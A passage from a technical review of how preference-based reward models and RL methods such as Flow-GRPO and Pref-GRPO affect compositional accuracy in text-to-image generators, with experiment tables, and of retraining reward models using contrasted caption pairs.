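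The proxy in this theorem leaves some attributes out completely. Neth (2026) objected that a proxy might instead include everything in a simplified form, and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to that case. Its proxy increases in every attribute but may trade them off at the wrong rates. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the feasible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind is guaranteed to push utility to a level $\eta$ or below in the limit of strong optimization exactly when some state on the frontier has utility $\eta$ or below.

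In an example from Cross and colleagues, people want a restaurant to balance the number of meals with customer satisfaction. An automated manager whose objective includes both can still end up serving as many meals as possible with no customer satisfaction. This is closer to how a typical reward model behaves, since most give correct composition some weight but too little. However, they prove only that a harmful proxy exists, and don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

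Image generation may not meet several of the conditions in the original theorem:

- **A shared limit.** Drawing three cups instead of four doesn't use up anything that gloss needs, and 6% of the images in the gloss example have both. The assumption seems more plausible for peripheral content, since minor objects take up space that a larger and more attractive main subject could fill.
- **A low enough minimum.** The share of images with the right count can't fall below zero, so the loss from neglecting it has a limit. Whether that loss outweighs the gain in beauty depends on what the user wanted the image for.
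- **Complete optimization.** Best-of-n uses a limited number of draws, and RL post-training usually has a KL penalty and stops after a set number of steps.
- **More is always better.** A fourth cup is not an improvement on three. The attribute would have to be something like accuracy of the count, which has a natural maximum.

The theorem is therefore mainly useful for identifying requirements at risk, which are those that compete with rewarded features for something limited. It doesn't show that optimizing a preference score must make composition worse, though such losses do occur in practice. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Arena-T2I Hard* that a generator trained only on HPSv3 became less faithful to its prompts.

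Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the optimizer leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility. A KL penalty limits only the total change, so omitted attributes can still change. In the gloss example at $\beta = 0.5$, a divergence of 0.39 was enough to lower the correct share by 11 percentage points.

### How GRPO magnifies small score gaps

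*Flow-GRPO* is a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which an image's standardized score is called its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the $G$ scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, write out the gradient and show that, apart from clipping and the KL term, it contains a factor of $1/\sigma_r$. They call the effect an "illusory advantage", because a group of nearly identical images can produce as strong an update as a group with large differences in quality.

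In the original gloss example, this leads training to discourage images with the correct count, even though the score has no term for the count. In a large group of images, the glossy ones have an advantage of about 1.20 and the matte ones −0.83. Images with the correct count are mostly matte, so their average advantage is −0.43, while images with a wrong count average 0.18.

None of these figures would change if the reward for gloss were 0.001 instead of 1. In the exact KL-penalized optimum, a reward that small would have almost no effect at $\beta = 0.5$, and the correct share would stay at 30.0%. GRPO scales up the reward difference before applying the penalty, so the penalty no longer protects against trivial preferences. Implementations often add a small constant to $\sigma_r$, but this helps only when the spread is not much larger than the constant.

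As in the wet street example, magnification helps when the images in a group are otherwise alike, but it doesn't change the correlation between the score and correctness.

Tang and colleagues point out a related problem that would affect even a perfect reward model. On an easy prompt, nearly every image in a group may be good, yet those below the group's high average get negative advantages. To address this, they rank the images and use only the $k$ best and $k$ worst to calculate the mean and standard deviation and to update the generator. This widens the contrast within the group, but if every image is correct, training still discourages the $k$ worst.

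### Pairwise win rates

Pref-GRPO replaces the score with a win rate. A judge compares every image in a group with every other one, and the reward for image $i$ is the share of comparisons it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$ is 1 if the judge prefers image $i$ to image $j$ and 0 otherwise. GRPO then standardizes the win rates as usual. Wang and colleagues argue that choosing the better of two similar images is easier than giving each a well-calibrated score, and that win rates spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 instead of clustering.

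The Pref-GRPO paper trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, drawing eight images for each and judging them with UnifiedReward-Think, the reasoning version of UnifiedReward. The main comparison was a generator trained on UnifiedReward's ordinary scores. Its images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style while the reward kept rising, which did not happen with the Pref-GRPO generator. On UniGenBench, the paper's 600-prompt benchmark, the Pref-GRPO generator scored 69.5, compared with 63.6 for the generator trained on ordinary scores and 61.3 for the original FLUX.1-dev.

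On T2I-CompBench, which tests composition, Pref-GRPO scored higher than training on UnifiedReward's scores for counts (65.9 vs. 62.5) and positions in depth (44.0 vs. 40.0), but both methods scored 28.9 for positions in the plane of the picture, such as left and right.

This comparison changes both the form of the reward and the model that supplies it, so some of the improvement may come from UnifiedReward-Think judging pairs better than UnifiedReward judges single images. A win rate also can't correct a blind spot. If the judge picked the glossier image in each pair, the correct images in the gloss example would win less often, just as they score lower.

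Win rates don't stop small gaps from being magnified either. Any strict ranking of eight images gives win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, and standardizing turns these into advantages from −1.53 to 1.53, even if the images are equally good and the ranking is arbitrary. In some groups, win rates magnify small gaps more than ordinary standardization does. If four images score 0.881, 0.882, 0.883 and 0.930, ordinary standardization gives the first three nearly equal advantages, between −0.63 and −0.53, and the fourth 1.73. Win rates from a judge that ranked them in the same order would give −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the third image would get a positive advantage even though its score is almost the same as the first's. The method therefore depends on the judge ranking close pairs correctly. It does reduce the influence of a single extreme score, since an image can't do better than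 win every comparison.

Standardizing also causes a problem when a developer adds a second reward to fix a blind spot. As Ban and colleagues explain, the reward with the larger spread within a group dominates the standardized sum. If a preference score has a standard deviation of 2 and an unrelated reward for correct counts has one of 0.1, the count contributes only about 0.05 standard deviations to the advantage. They use GDPO, which standardizes each reward separately before adding them, so both contribute equally unless the developer weights them differently. This keeps the preference score from dominating the count, but it also magnifies small errors in the count reward when every image in the group has the same number of cups.

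## What generators trained on preference scores leave out

Training a generator on a score that barely reflects composition could improve composition, damage it or leave it unchanged, and only experiments can show which happens. The most informative experiments keep the generator, prompts and algorithm fixed, change only the reward, and measure composition with a separate test.

### One reward model with and without shared-image pairs

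Su and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of this kind, between their two reward models tuned from Qwen3-2B. One was tuned on preference pairs alone and the other on shared-image pairs as well, with otherwise identical training. The two predict human preferences equally well, so the usual test of a reward model would not have distinguished them.

They then used each reward model to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, with eight images per prompt. The RL algorithm, from *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), converts each image's score, relative to the average for its prompt, into a number between 0 and 1. Training then moves the generator towards images with high numbers and away from those with low numbers.

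GenEval accuracy fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50 when the reward model was trained only on preference pairs. It reached 61.5% when shared-image pairs were added to the reward model's training. On a second generator, SANA, the preference-only reward did not improve accuracy, while the reward trained with shared-image pairs raised it to about 56%.

The difference doesn't seem to be specific to GenEval's detector. Su and colleagues also tested the trained Stable Diffusion generators on 900 prompts from T2I-CompBench, which uses other models to check colours, positions and counts, and the preference-only generator did worse on all three. Its images didn't score higher for looks either, as an aesthetic predictor gave both generators an average of 6.42 on held-out prompts.

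Despite the fall from 46% to 39%, the generator may still have ended up better than it started. To make the starting images poor, Su and colleagues used only ten denoising steps and no classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that computes each step both with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Zheng and colleagues measured the untrained generator at 24% on GenEval without guidance and 63% with it. Their settings differed somewhat, but if Su and colleagues' generator also started near 24%, training on the preference-only reward first raised its accuracy a great deal and then lost part of the gain. The 61.5% reached with the better reward is also no higher than the untrained generator's score with guidance.

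The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the reward model's training data affect composition, but weaker evidence that preference training would harm a generator in normal use. Su and colleagues also don't report repeating the RL runs with different random seeds, but a gap of more than 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same two reward models performed almost equally well in best-of-n across four generators, with the preference-only model marginally worse at some values of $n$. With SmolVLM2 in place of Qwen3-2B, the best of 50 images from FLUX.1-schnell passed GenEval 72.1% of the time without shared-image pairs and 73.7% with them. One likely reason is that best-of-n selects only among the original generator's images, whereas RL scores new images after every update, so a slight bias that has little effect in best-of-n may accumulate and harm the generator during training.

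### PickScore and text rendering as rewards

Other evidence comes from copies of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that researchers each trained with *Flow-GRPO* on a single reward. One such reward is PickScore, and another measures text rendering. In the text-rendering task, the prompt specifies the words on a sign, and the reward falls with each wrong character in the picture. Neither reward directly measures the number or position of objects.

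In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained their own generators on each reward. Zheng and colleagues instead tested the checkpoints that Liu and colleagues released with *Flow-GRPO*. In both papers, the generator scores 63% on GenEval before training.

| Reward | Tested by | KL penalty | Training steps | GenEval afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Wang and colleagues | No | 1,020 | 67 |
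| PickScore | Zheng and colleagues | Probably | About 4,000 | 54 |
| Text rendering | Wang and colleagues | No | 480 | 52 |
| Text rendering | Zheng and colleagues | Probably | About 2,000 | 66 |

In one of the two papers, PickScore training raises the GenEval score slightly and text training lowers it sharply. The other paper reports the reverse. GenEval has 553 prompts, so changes of 3 or 4 points could be chance, but losses of 9 and 11 points are too large for that.

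The KL penalty probably explains the disagreement over text rendering. Zheng and colleagues don't state whether the released checkpoints were trained with one, but their measurements match the penalized runs in *Flow-GRPO*. For the text-trained generator, Liu and colleagues report an average ImageReward score of 0.95 with the penalty and 0.58 without it, and Zheng and colleagues measured 0.95. Wang and colleagues applied no penalty. In their run, lettering filled more of the picture as training went on, until the rest of the scene collapsed, so the generator would naturally lose objects.

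The penalty can't explain the PickScore results, because there the penalized generator got worse at composition and the unpenalized one did not. Training length is a more likely explanation, since the released checkpoint trained for about four times as many steps, although average PickScore on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts rose by about 1.6 in both cases. Composition may have improved early and then declined, as in Su and colleagues' preference-only run, but neither paper reports GenEval scores at intermediate steps of PickScore training. Some of the drop could also come from the GenEval detector failing to recognize objects that the generator now draws in a more stylized way.

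The released PickScore checkpoint lost nine points on GenEval, but its scores rose on three other preference models: ImageReward (from 0.85 to 1.29 on average), HPSv2.1 and UnifiedReward. Developers often use a second preference model to check for reward hacking, but if it has the same blind spots as the first, a drop in compositional accuracy won't show up in either score.

PickScore training also improved text rendering, which PickScore was not built to check. The share of text rendered correctly rose from 58% to 64% in Wang and colleagues' run and from 59% to 68% in the released checkpoint. The cleaner images that people prefer may also tend to have more legible lettering.

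### Why the optimizer matters as well as the reward

*GRPO-Guard* is mainly about a fault in the training algorithm. *Flow-GRPO* limits each update by comparing how probable a denoising step is under the new generator and under the old one. If the ratio $q$ of these probabilities leaves a narrow band around 1, the algorithm stops pushing further in that direction. For a flow-matching generator, the ratio works out as

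$$\log q = -\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2s^2} - \frac{\Delta \cdot \epsilon}{s},$$

where $\Delta$ is the shift in the step's mean, $s$ is the size of the noise added at that step and $\epsilon$ is the random draw of noise. The second term averages zero and the first is always negative, so the log-ratio sits below zero on average. The upper limit, which should restrain updates towards images with above-average scores, then has little effect. Wang and colleagues found that it stopped no updates at all in their *Flow-GRPO* run.

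Their correction removes the first term, rescales the second and evens out the size of the updates across denoising steps. With text rendering as the reward, the corrected algorithm reached 93% text accuracy and 65% on GenEval, compared with 94% and 52% for the original. With PickScore as the reward, it reached 70% on GenEval instead of 67%, with a slightly higher PickScore. The two text runs used the same reward and reached nearly the same text accuracy but differed by 13 points in composition, so how much a generator loses can't be predicted from the reward model alone.

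The correction doesn't give the score any new information. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't remove reward hacking that comes from the limits of the reward model. The fault doesn't always harm composition. When they trained FLUX.1-dev on text rendering with DanceGRPO, a similar algorithm that also lacked the correction and the penalty, the model's GenEval score stayed at 63%.

### Selecting from more candidates

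Best-of-n avoids these training complications. Su and colleagues drew 200 random subsets of each size from their 50 images per prompt to measure how each reward model performs as the number of candidates grows. The table gives the percentage of selected images that pass GenEval.

| Reward model | FLUX.1-schnell, n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 50 | SD-Turbo, n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
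| CLIP | 70.8 | 73.4 | 75.7 | 54.0 | 57.4 | 57.3 |
| ImageReward | 71.1 | 73.8 | 74.9 | 54.9 | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| PickScore | 70.1 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 53.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| HPSv2 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 71.8 | 52.9 | 56.0 | 57.9 |
| HPSv3 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 53.7 | 58.4 | 62.4 |
| VQAScore | 70.2 | 73.1 | 75.3 | 53.8 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| UnifiedReward | 70.9 | 73.4 | 74.5 | 54.8 | 59.0 | 62.0 |

On FLUX.1-schnell, PickScore and HPSv2 stop improving results after about 16 candidates. Going from 4 candidates to 50 gains only 1.5 points with PickScore, barely more than the variation between random subsets at $n = 4$. The same increase gains 4.9 points with plain CLIP. Preference training may have weakened the CLIP models behind PickScore and HPSv2 at this task.

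The pattern reverses on SD-Turbo, a weaker generator. PickScore gains seven points and is still improving at 50 images, while CLIP peaks at 57.8% with 30 to 40 candidates and then falls slightly. Su and colleagues don't explain why. A likely reason is that SD-Turbo often produces malformed objects, which GenEval's detector fails to recognize, so choosing the better-looking image would also raise GenEval accuracy. This would help FLUX.1-schnell much less, because its objects are usually well formed already. Better detection of missing objects can't explain PickScore's advantage, because CLIP did better on that part of the caption test.

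The best selector also varies by generator. UnifiedReward is the strongest of the seven on SANA, and HPSv3 is the strongest on Bagel, which also works as a language model. A reward model chosen for its results on one generator may be mediocre on another.

### Lost styles and settings

In one of Su and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for a "2d, vector illustration, logo" on a "white background", but a generator trained on HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background. They found that HPSv3 training tended to produce photorealistic, conventionally attractive faces whatever the prompt asked for. The generator trained on ImageReward followed prompts reasonably well, but its images were less sharp.

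HPSv3's training data includes real photographs, and the model gives attractive faces higher scores, which could explain this bias. An image would then score lower for following any part of a prompt that rules out a photograph of an attractive person.

GenEval would not detect this kind of neglect. Its prompts ask for "a photo of" some objects, so a generator that turns every request into a photograph loses no points. The GenEval results in this section therefore do not measure style or background, which may be where preference training does the most harm. T2I-CompBench's tests of colour, position and count have the same gap.

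Wang and colleagues describe a related loss of surroundings in what an over-optimized generator predicts during the first, noisiest steps of denoising, when the layout of an image takes shape. Its predictions were simple and uniform, usually showing only the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, and little of the wider scene. The generator had also become worse at adding fine detail in the last steps. If the early steps leave the setting empty, the wet street behind the cups is unlikely to appear later.

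These are selected images, and neither paper counts how often such losses occur. But the images do show that a generator can drop a requirement that takes up much of the picture if the score depends mainly on the subject.

### Rewards for appearance, for objects and for both

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared different types of reward on the same generator. They used Janus-Pro, which produces images one token at a time, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each training run lasted about 3,000 steps and used one of four rewards:

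- HPSv2, which stands for human preference
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
- ORM, a fine-tuned VLM that judges whether the image matches the prompt
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together

Training on each reward mostly improved the measures most similar to it. HPSv2 training raised the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but lowered the detector and ORM scores. In the 1-billion version, the measured scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. The images had vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, with objects less accurate and less well placed. Training on the detector or ORM raised those scores but lowered the preference and aesthetic scores. The images became simpler, with a few central objects and less variety.

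A reward for objects can therefore cause neglect too. The detector checks for the objects named in the prompt, which are easy to find in a plain scene. The cups and the plate would probably appear, but neither the detector's score nor its training does much to make the generator draw the street well.

Hong and colleagues also tested the finished generators on two benchmarks that measure how well images match their prompts. WISE uses GPT-4o to score how consistent images are with prompts that often require outside knowledge, such as one for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. LMM4LMM uses a fine-tuned model to score how well image and text correspond. The table shows both scores multiplied by 100.

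| Reward | WISE, 1B | WISE, 7B | LMM4LMM, 1B | LMM4LMM, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.2 | 43.4 | 50.6 | 54.2 |
| HPSv2 | 29.6 | 41.6 | 50.7 | 52.1 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.1 | 44.5 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| ORM | 32.1 | 44.2 | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 31.9 | 47.8 | 53.7 | 55.4 |

These results are more mixed than the training curves. Training on HPSv2 scores raised the smaller generator's WISE score by more than five points but lowered the larger one's by almost two. On LMM4LMM, the smaller generator's score barely changed and the larger one's fell again. Both benchmarks measure prompt-following in general, so they don't show whether relations, counts or missing objects caused the changes.

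Training on the combined reward gave better results on WISE than training on HPSv2 or the detector alone, especially with the larger generator. On LMM4LMM, it did about as well as the detector alone. Combining the rewards thus prevented the decline that HPSv2 caused on its own, but the images still looked over-saturated because training still favoured gains in HPSv2. Hong and colleagues therefore call the combined reward a partial remedy.

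Combining two rewards also can't correct a fault that both miss. Under all four rewards, the generators produced bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair made from the same prompt, with such artefacts in only one of the two images. HPSv2 gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

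They therefore built another reward, ArtifactReward, by asking a VLM whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. They refined the question's wording automatically, using about 200 labelled images. Adding this reward to HPSv2 raised the larger generator's realism score on WISE from 47.5 to 66.1. Its consistency score rose only from 41.6 to 42.6, still below the untrained generator's 43.4. An added reward can therefore fix the fault it measures while doing little for the requirements that HPSv2 neglects.

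### When preference training improves composition

Preference training has also produced clear gains. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested generators trained with Diffusion-DPO, which trains the generator directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or RL. The pairs come from Pick-a-Pic, so the source of the signal is the same. The table gives GenEval accuracy before and after training.

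| GenEval task | SD 1.5 (%) | After Diffusion-DPO | SDXL (%) | After Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 97.8 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 98.8 |
| Two objects | 41.2 | 43.4 | 79.6 | 84.3 |
| Count | 37.2 | 39.4 | 41.9 | 45.0 |
| Colour | 75.5 | 79.3 | 87.2 | 86.4 |
| Two objects with different colours | 6.0 | 9.0 | 26.5 | 29.8 |
| Position | 5.0 | 6.3 | 12.8 | 10.8 |
| Average | 43.8 | 45.9 | 57.8 | 59.2 |

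SD 1.5 improved on every task. SDXL improved most on drawing both requested objects and did slightly worse on position, by eight images out of 400. On T2I-CompBench, SDXL's score rose from 62.8 to 71.8 for colour and from 55.9 to 64.4 for texture, but only from 21.8 to 22.6 for spatial relations.

The gains are largest for objects and attributes, which the older reward models also respond to, and smallest for positions, where those models perform at chance. The choices in Pick-a-Pic seem to contain useful information about whether a cup is present and what colour it is, but very little about which side of the plate it is on.

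The training images matter too. Fine-tuning on the preferred images alone raised SD 1.5's GenEval average to 48.8% but lowered SDXL's to 54.6%, plausibly because many of these images were better than what SD 1.5 could produce but worse than what SDXL could.

Xu and colleagues also changed how the preference signal spreads over the image. Diffusion-DPO applies each human choice equally to every part of a picture. ToPO gives more weight to the places and denoising steps where a frozen copy of the generator responds differently to the two images, and still more where the copy's attention links those places to words in the prompt. Both runs used the same human choices and started from the version of SD 1.5 fine-tuned on preferred images, which averaged 48.8% on GenEval. Training with equal weights lowered the average to 47.1%, while ToPO raised it to 50.9%.

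Assigning the same weights at random gave 49.3%, so part of the benefit may come just from the weights being uneven. Each figure comes from a single training run. In a separate test, ToPO gave words for colours, shapes and textures 26% to 40% more weight than other words in the prompt, but gave no extra weight to words for counts and spatial relations.

The experiments suggest that the outcome depends first on which errors the generator still makes. Weak generators leave out objects, mix up colours and draw things too badly to recognize. Preference scores respond to all of these errors, so optimizing for them can improve composition. This fits the gains for SD 1.5, for the smaller Janus-Pro on WISE and for selection from SD-Turbo's images. It would also explain the early rise in Su and colleagues' preference-only run, if the generator did start near 24%. Stronger generators make fewer such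 errors. Their remaining errors are wrong positions, wrong counts and ignored styles, about which the score provides little information, so optimizing for it can improve composition less and harm it more.

After that, the result depends on how far training moves the generator and how tightly its updates are constrained. Long training can use up the easy gains and then keep changing the images in ways the score doesn't penalize. The text-rendering runs show that a KL penalty or a working limit on updates can prevent some of this damage, but the released PickScore checkpoint lost nine points even though it was probably trained with a penalty.

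Generator strength is the least certain part of this explanation. The supporting studies differ in their rewards, algorithms and benchmarks, and only Hong and colleagues compare two sizes of one generator under the same reward. A direct test would be to train several generators of different strength on one preference score and track missing objects, colours, counts and positions separately during training.

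## Retraining reward models with contrasted pairs and detailed human feedback

A preference pair records which image people liked better but not why, and a reward model can often fit it without checking composition. Developers can keep a learned score and improve this supervision in two ways. They can add training examples in which only composition separates the right answer from the wrong one, or they can ask annotators for more detail, such as which words of the prompt an image gets wrong.

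### Picking the true prompt among altered ones

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, trained a reward model on about 27,500 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The prompts combined an object with a count, a colour, a background or all three, as in "two green dogs on the table". Annotators marked each image as good or bad, and the reward model, a small network that takes CLIP's image and text vectors as input, learned to predict their labels.

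For every image labelled good, they added a second task. A program wrote several altered prompts, and the reward model had to pick out the original, $c_1$, from all $N$:

$$P(c_1 \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,c_1)/T\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\big(r(x,c_j)/T\big)}.$$

The loss for this task is $-\log P(c_1 \mid x)$, which they added to the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.5. With two prompts and $T = 1$, the task loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss for a shared-image pair.

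The extra task made the reward model better at predicting which of two images people would prefer, both for prompts seen in training and for prompts about new objects, where its accuracy reached about 80%.

How much a model learns from such a task depends on the altered prompts. Lee and colleagues give the example of "red dog" against "blue dog" and "green dog", which differ only in colour, so the model has to recognize the colour to choose correctly. But their published pseudocode draws the number, colour, object and setting at random each time. The correct prompt for an image of two green dogs in the sea would then usually be set against prompts like "five red cats in the forest", and the model could choose correctly just by recognizing the dogs. The alterations didn't cover relations, but they did cover backgrounds, which the later training sets described below don't alter.

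Lee and colleagues also used the complete reward model to select images. They drew 16 images per prompt, kept the four with the highest scores, and compared these with four random ones. In 46% of comparisons, at least seven of nine raters found that the selected images matched the prompt better, and image quality was no worse. Fine-tuning the generator on the scores improved the match a little further but made the images look worse than the selected ones. These tests don't show how much the extra task contributed, because they used only the complete reward model.

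### Calibrating a score against contrasting prompts

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, applied a similar contrast without retraining the reward model. Their method, TextNorm, scores an image under its own prompt $c$ and under $k$ contrasting prompts $c_1, \dots, c_k$, then computes

$$r_{\text{norm}}(x,c) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,c)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(r(x,c)/\tau\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \exp\big(r(x,c_i)/\tau\big)}.$$

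Kim and colleagues describe the result as a measure of the reward model's confidence. The image-only part of the score, $a(x)$, cancels because it multiplies every term in the fraction by the same factor, $\exp(a(x)/\tau)$.

Suppose the prompt asks for three cups and the contrasting prompts ask for two and four. A glossy image of four cups scores 1.0 for "three", 0.7 for "two" and 1.2 for "four". A duller image of three cups scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 on the same prompts. The glossy image has the higher ordinary score for "three", 1.0 to 0.6. With $\tau = 1$, the normalized scores are 0.34 for the glossy image and 0.41 for the correct one, so the correct image ranks higher.

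To test the method, Kim and colleagues collected human judgments of whether images matched their prompts, with 50 images for each of 550 prompts (27,500 in total). They computed AUROC separately for each prompt, so it compares only images for the same prompt, as best-of-n does.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.764 |
| PickScore, normalized with random prompts | 0.641 |
| PickScore, normalized with prompts from a language model | 0.780 |
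| PickScore and ImageReward, both normalized and combined | 0.822 |

Well-chosen contrasts improved PickScore by only 0.016. Adding a second reward model raised it by more than twice as much. Random prompts made the score considerably worse, probably because they added noise without testing anything relevant. To get useful alternatives, Kim and colleagues gave the language model examples of common generator failures, such as a wrong number of objects.

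The combined version reached an AUROC of 0.807 on counting, compared with 0.731 for ordinary PickScore. These figures may be slightly inflated, because Kim and colleagues tuned the method's settings on the same benchmark. Only ten of the 550 prompts were specifically about spatial relations, so the averages are weak evidence of performance on those.

Normalization can't add an ability the reward model lacks. If the reward model always gives an image the same score for "left" and "right", comparing the two prompts gives one half whether or not the image is correct. The method also needs an extra score for every contrasting prompt, which adds up when thousands of images are scored during RL.

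In human evaluations, generators fine-tuned on TextNorm scores won about twice as many comparisons on prompt-following as those fine-tuned on ordinary scores, with similar image quality. With RL, prompt-following improved even more, but image quality fell. Kim and colleagues suspect that quality fell because the annotators whose labels they used for tuning had judged mainly whether images matched their prompts. Another possible reason, based on the algebra, is that removing $a(x)$ also removes most of the reward for beauty.

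### Training on shared-image pairs

Su and colleagues put the contrast into the training data and kept the preference pairs, so the reward model still learned what people find attractive. They call their shared-image pairs CrossPairs. No new annotation was necessary, because they converted five existing datasets for visual reasoning:

| Dataset | Images | How the false caption differs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
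| CLEVR | Rendered scenes of simple shapes | Attributes change places between objects | 8,750 |
| SpatialSense | Photographs from Flickr | The relation is the opposite one | 9,712 |
| VSR | Photographs from COCO | The relation is the opposite one | 6,664 |
| TallyQA | Photographs of complex scenes | The count is one too high or too low | 10,318 |
| ColorSwap | AI-generated images | Colours change places between objects | 2,000 |

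The spatial datasets use only relations with a clear opposite, such as left and right or above and under. The false captions are close to the true ones. For a photograph of three cups, the false caption might be "four cups" or "two cups", so recognizing the cups doesn't help tell the captions apart. The 37,444 shared-image pairs make up 24% of the training data, and 119,765 preference pairs from ImageReward's dataset make up the rest.

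Both types of pair use the same scoring head and the same Bradley-Terry loss. Only the shared-image pairs force the model to use the prompt, because the image-only part of the score cancels.

Training on shared-image pairs also pushes the model to score true captions well above false ones. The caption test counts even a 0.05 lead as a full win, but the training loss at that margin is still 0.67, barely below the 0.69 for equal scores, and reducing it to 0.1 takes a margin of about 2.25. A wider margin makes it harder for lighting to outweigh a wrong count.

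However, shared-image pairs permit a shortcut of their own. Split the prompt-dependent part further into $m(x,c) = b(c) + k(x,c)$, where $b(c)$ depends only on the caption and $k(x,c)$ depends on how image and caption fit together. The loss for a shared-image pair is then

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\big[b(c_w) - b(c_l)\big] + \big[k(x,c_w) - k(x,c_l)\big]\Big).$$

A model can reduce this loss by learning which captions sound true, as CLIP probably did when Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained it on swapped captions. For example, if most photographs contain few objects, the smaller of two numbers is more often correct. ColorSwap largely avoids this problem because each caption is true of one image in a pair and false of the other. Preference pairs avoid it because both images share a prompt, so $b(c)$ cancels.

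The next table shows how adding shared-image pairs affected the two small VLMs that Su and colleagues tuned. All figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Test | Qwen3-2B, preferences only | With shared-image pairs | SmolVLM2, preferences only | With shared-image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 66.8 | 71.6 | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| SugarCrepe Add | 93.7 | 97.5 | 89.4 | 91.3 |
| SugarCrepe Replace | 88.1 | 92.8 | 86.8 | 90.1 |
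| SugarCrepe Swap | 84.4 | 91.9 | 71.4 | 76.5 |
| CV-Bench relations | 78.9 | 74.5 | 55.5 | 62.9 |
| WhatsUp | 73.2 | 92.2 | 59.8 | 66.7 |
| CV-Bench counts | 59.0 | 71.7 | 59.3 | 65.5 |
| CountBench | 82.9 | 90.2 | 70.5 | 70.3 |
| Average of the eight | 78.4 | 85.3 | 69.4 | 73.6 |
| Human preferences | 66.3 | 66.3 | 58.4 | 58.8 |

Neither model became worse at predicting human preferences. Qwen3-2B recovered almost everything it had lost through preference tuning, while SmolVLM2 recovered a little under two thirds.

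Qwen3-2B's fall on CV-Bench relations is surprising, because about 16,000 of the new pairs were about spatial relations. Su and colleagues write in their discussion that preference tuning alone lowered the score on this test by 19 points, which would turn the fall into a gain. But their published average of 78.4 is consistent only with the 78.9 in the table, so the fall is probably real. SmolVLM2 improved on the same test, which suggests that the fall is specific to one model or training run.

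### Checking the gains on generated images

The caption tests have the same form as the new training pairs, so a model could also do well on them by using the caption shortcut. MJ-Bench is a stricter check. Each example has two images generated from the same prompt and a human label for which one follows it better. Both images share a caption, so a preference for certain captions can't help. The table gives Qwen3-2B's accuracy in percent.

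| Training data | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Spatial relations | Actions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs only | 61.0 | 62.0 | 66.1 | 67.1 | 61.5 | 62.4 |
| With shared-image pairs | 65.7 | 66.4 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 68.0 |

Accuracy rose in every category, so at least part of what the model learned from captions carries over to choosing between images. But even after retraining, the reward model chose the wrong image in about a quarter of the pairs on counts and spatial relations, and in almost a third of all pairs.

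Su and colleagues also tested whether training on the same datasets without pairing them would work as well. They trained another version of Qwen3-2B on the original questions and answers with the ordinary text-prediction loss, alongside the preference pairs. It averaged 82.2% on the visual tests and 65.2% on human preferences, compared with 85.3% and 66.3% for the version trained on shared-image pairs. A little over half of the improvement on the visual tests came from the additional data itself, and the rest from turning it into pairs. The paired form can also be used with models that can't generate text, such as CLIP, although Su and colleagues did not try it on one.

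In best-of-50 selection, the retrained model's picks passed GenEval 64.5% of the time with SD-Turbo and 78.1% with FLUX.1-schnell, compared with 62.4% and 75.7% for the best of the seven existing reward models. The version tuned only on preferences was only slightly worse, so most of the lead probably comes from the choice of VLM and the tuning setup. The shared-image pairs made a large difference only in RL post-training.

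Retraining the reward model had little effect on the beauty of the generated images. An aesthetic predictor gave SANA's images an average score of 6.41 after RL with the retrained model and 6.50 after RL with the preference-only model. The retrained model predicted Pick-a-Pic's human choices, which neither model saw in training, with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 63.2% for the preference-only model.

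Su and colleagues did not vary the mix. The 24% share reflects how much data the five sources provided, so a larger preference dataset or a larger VLM might need a different proportion.

### SpatialScore and pairs of generated images

Tang and colleagues kept the usual form of a preference pair, with two images for one prompt, but controlled how the images differ. Their reward model, SpatialScore, learned from more than 80,000 pairs, which they produced in four steps:

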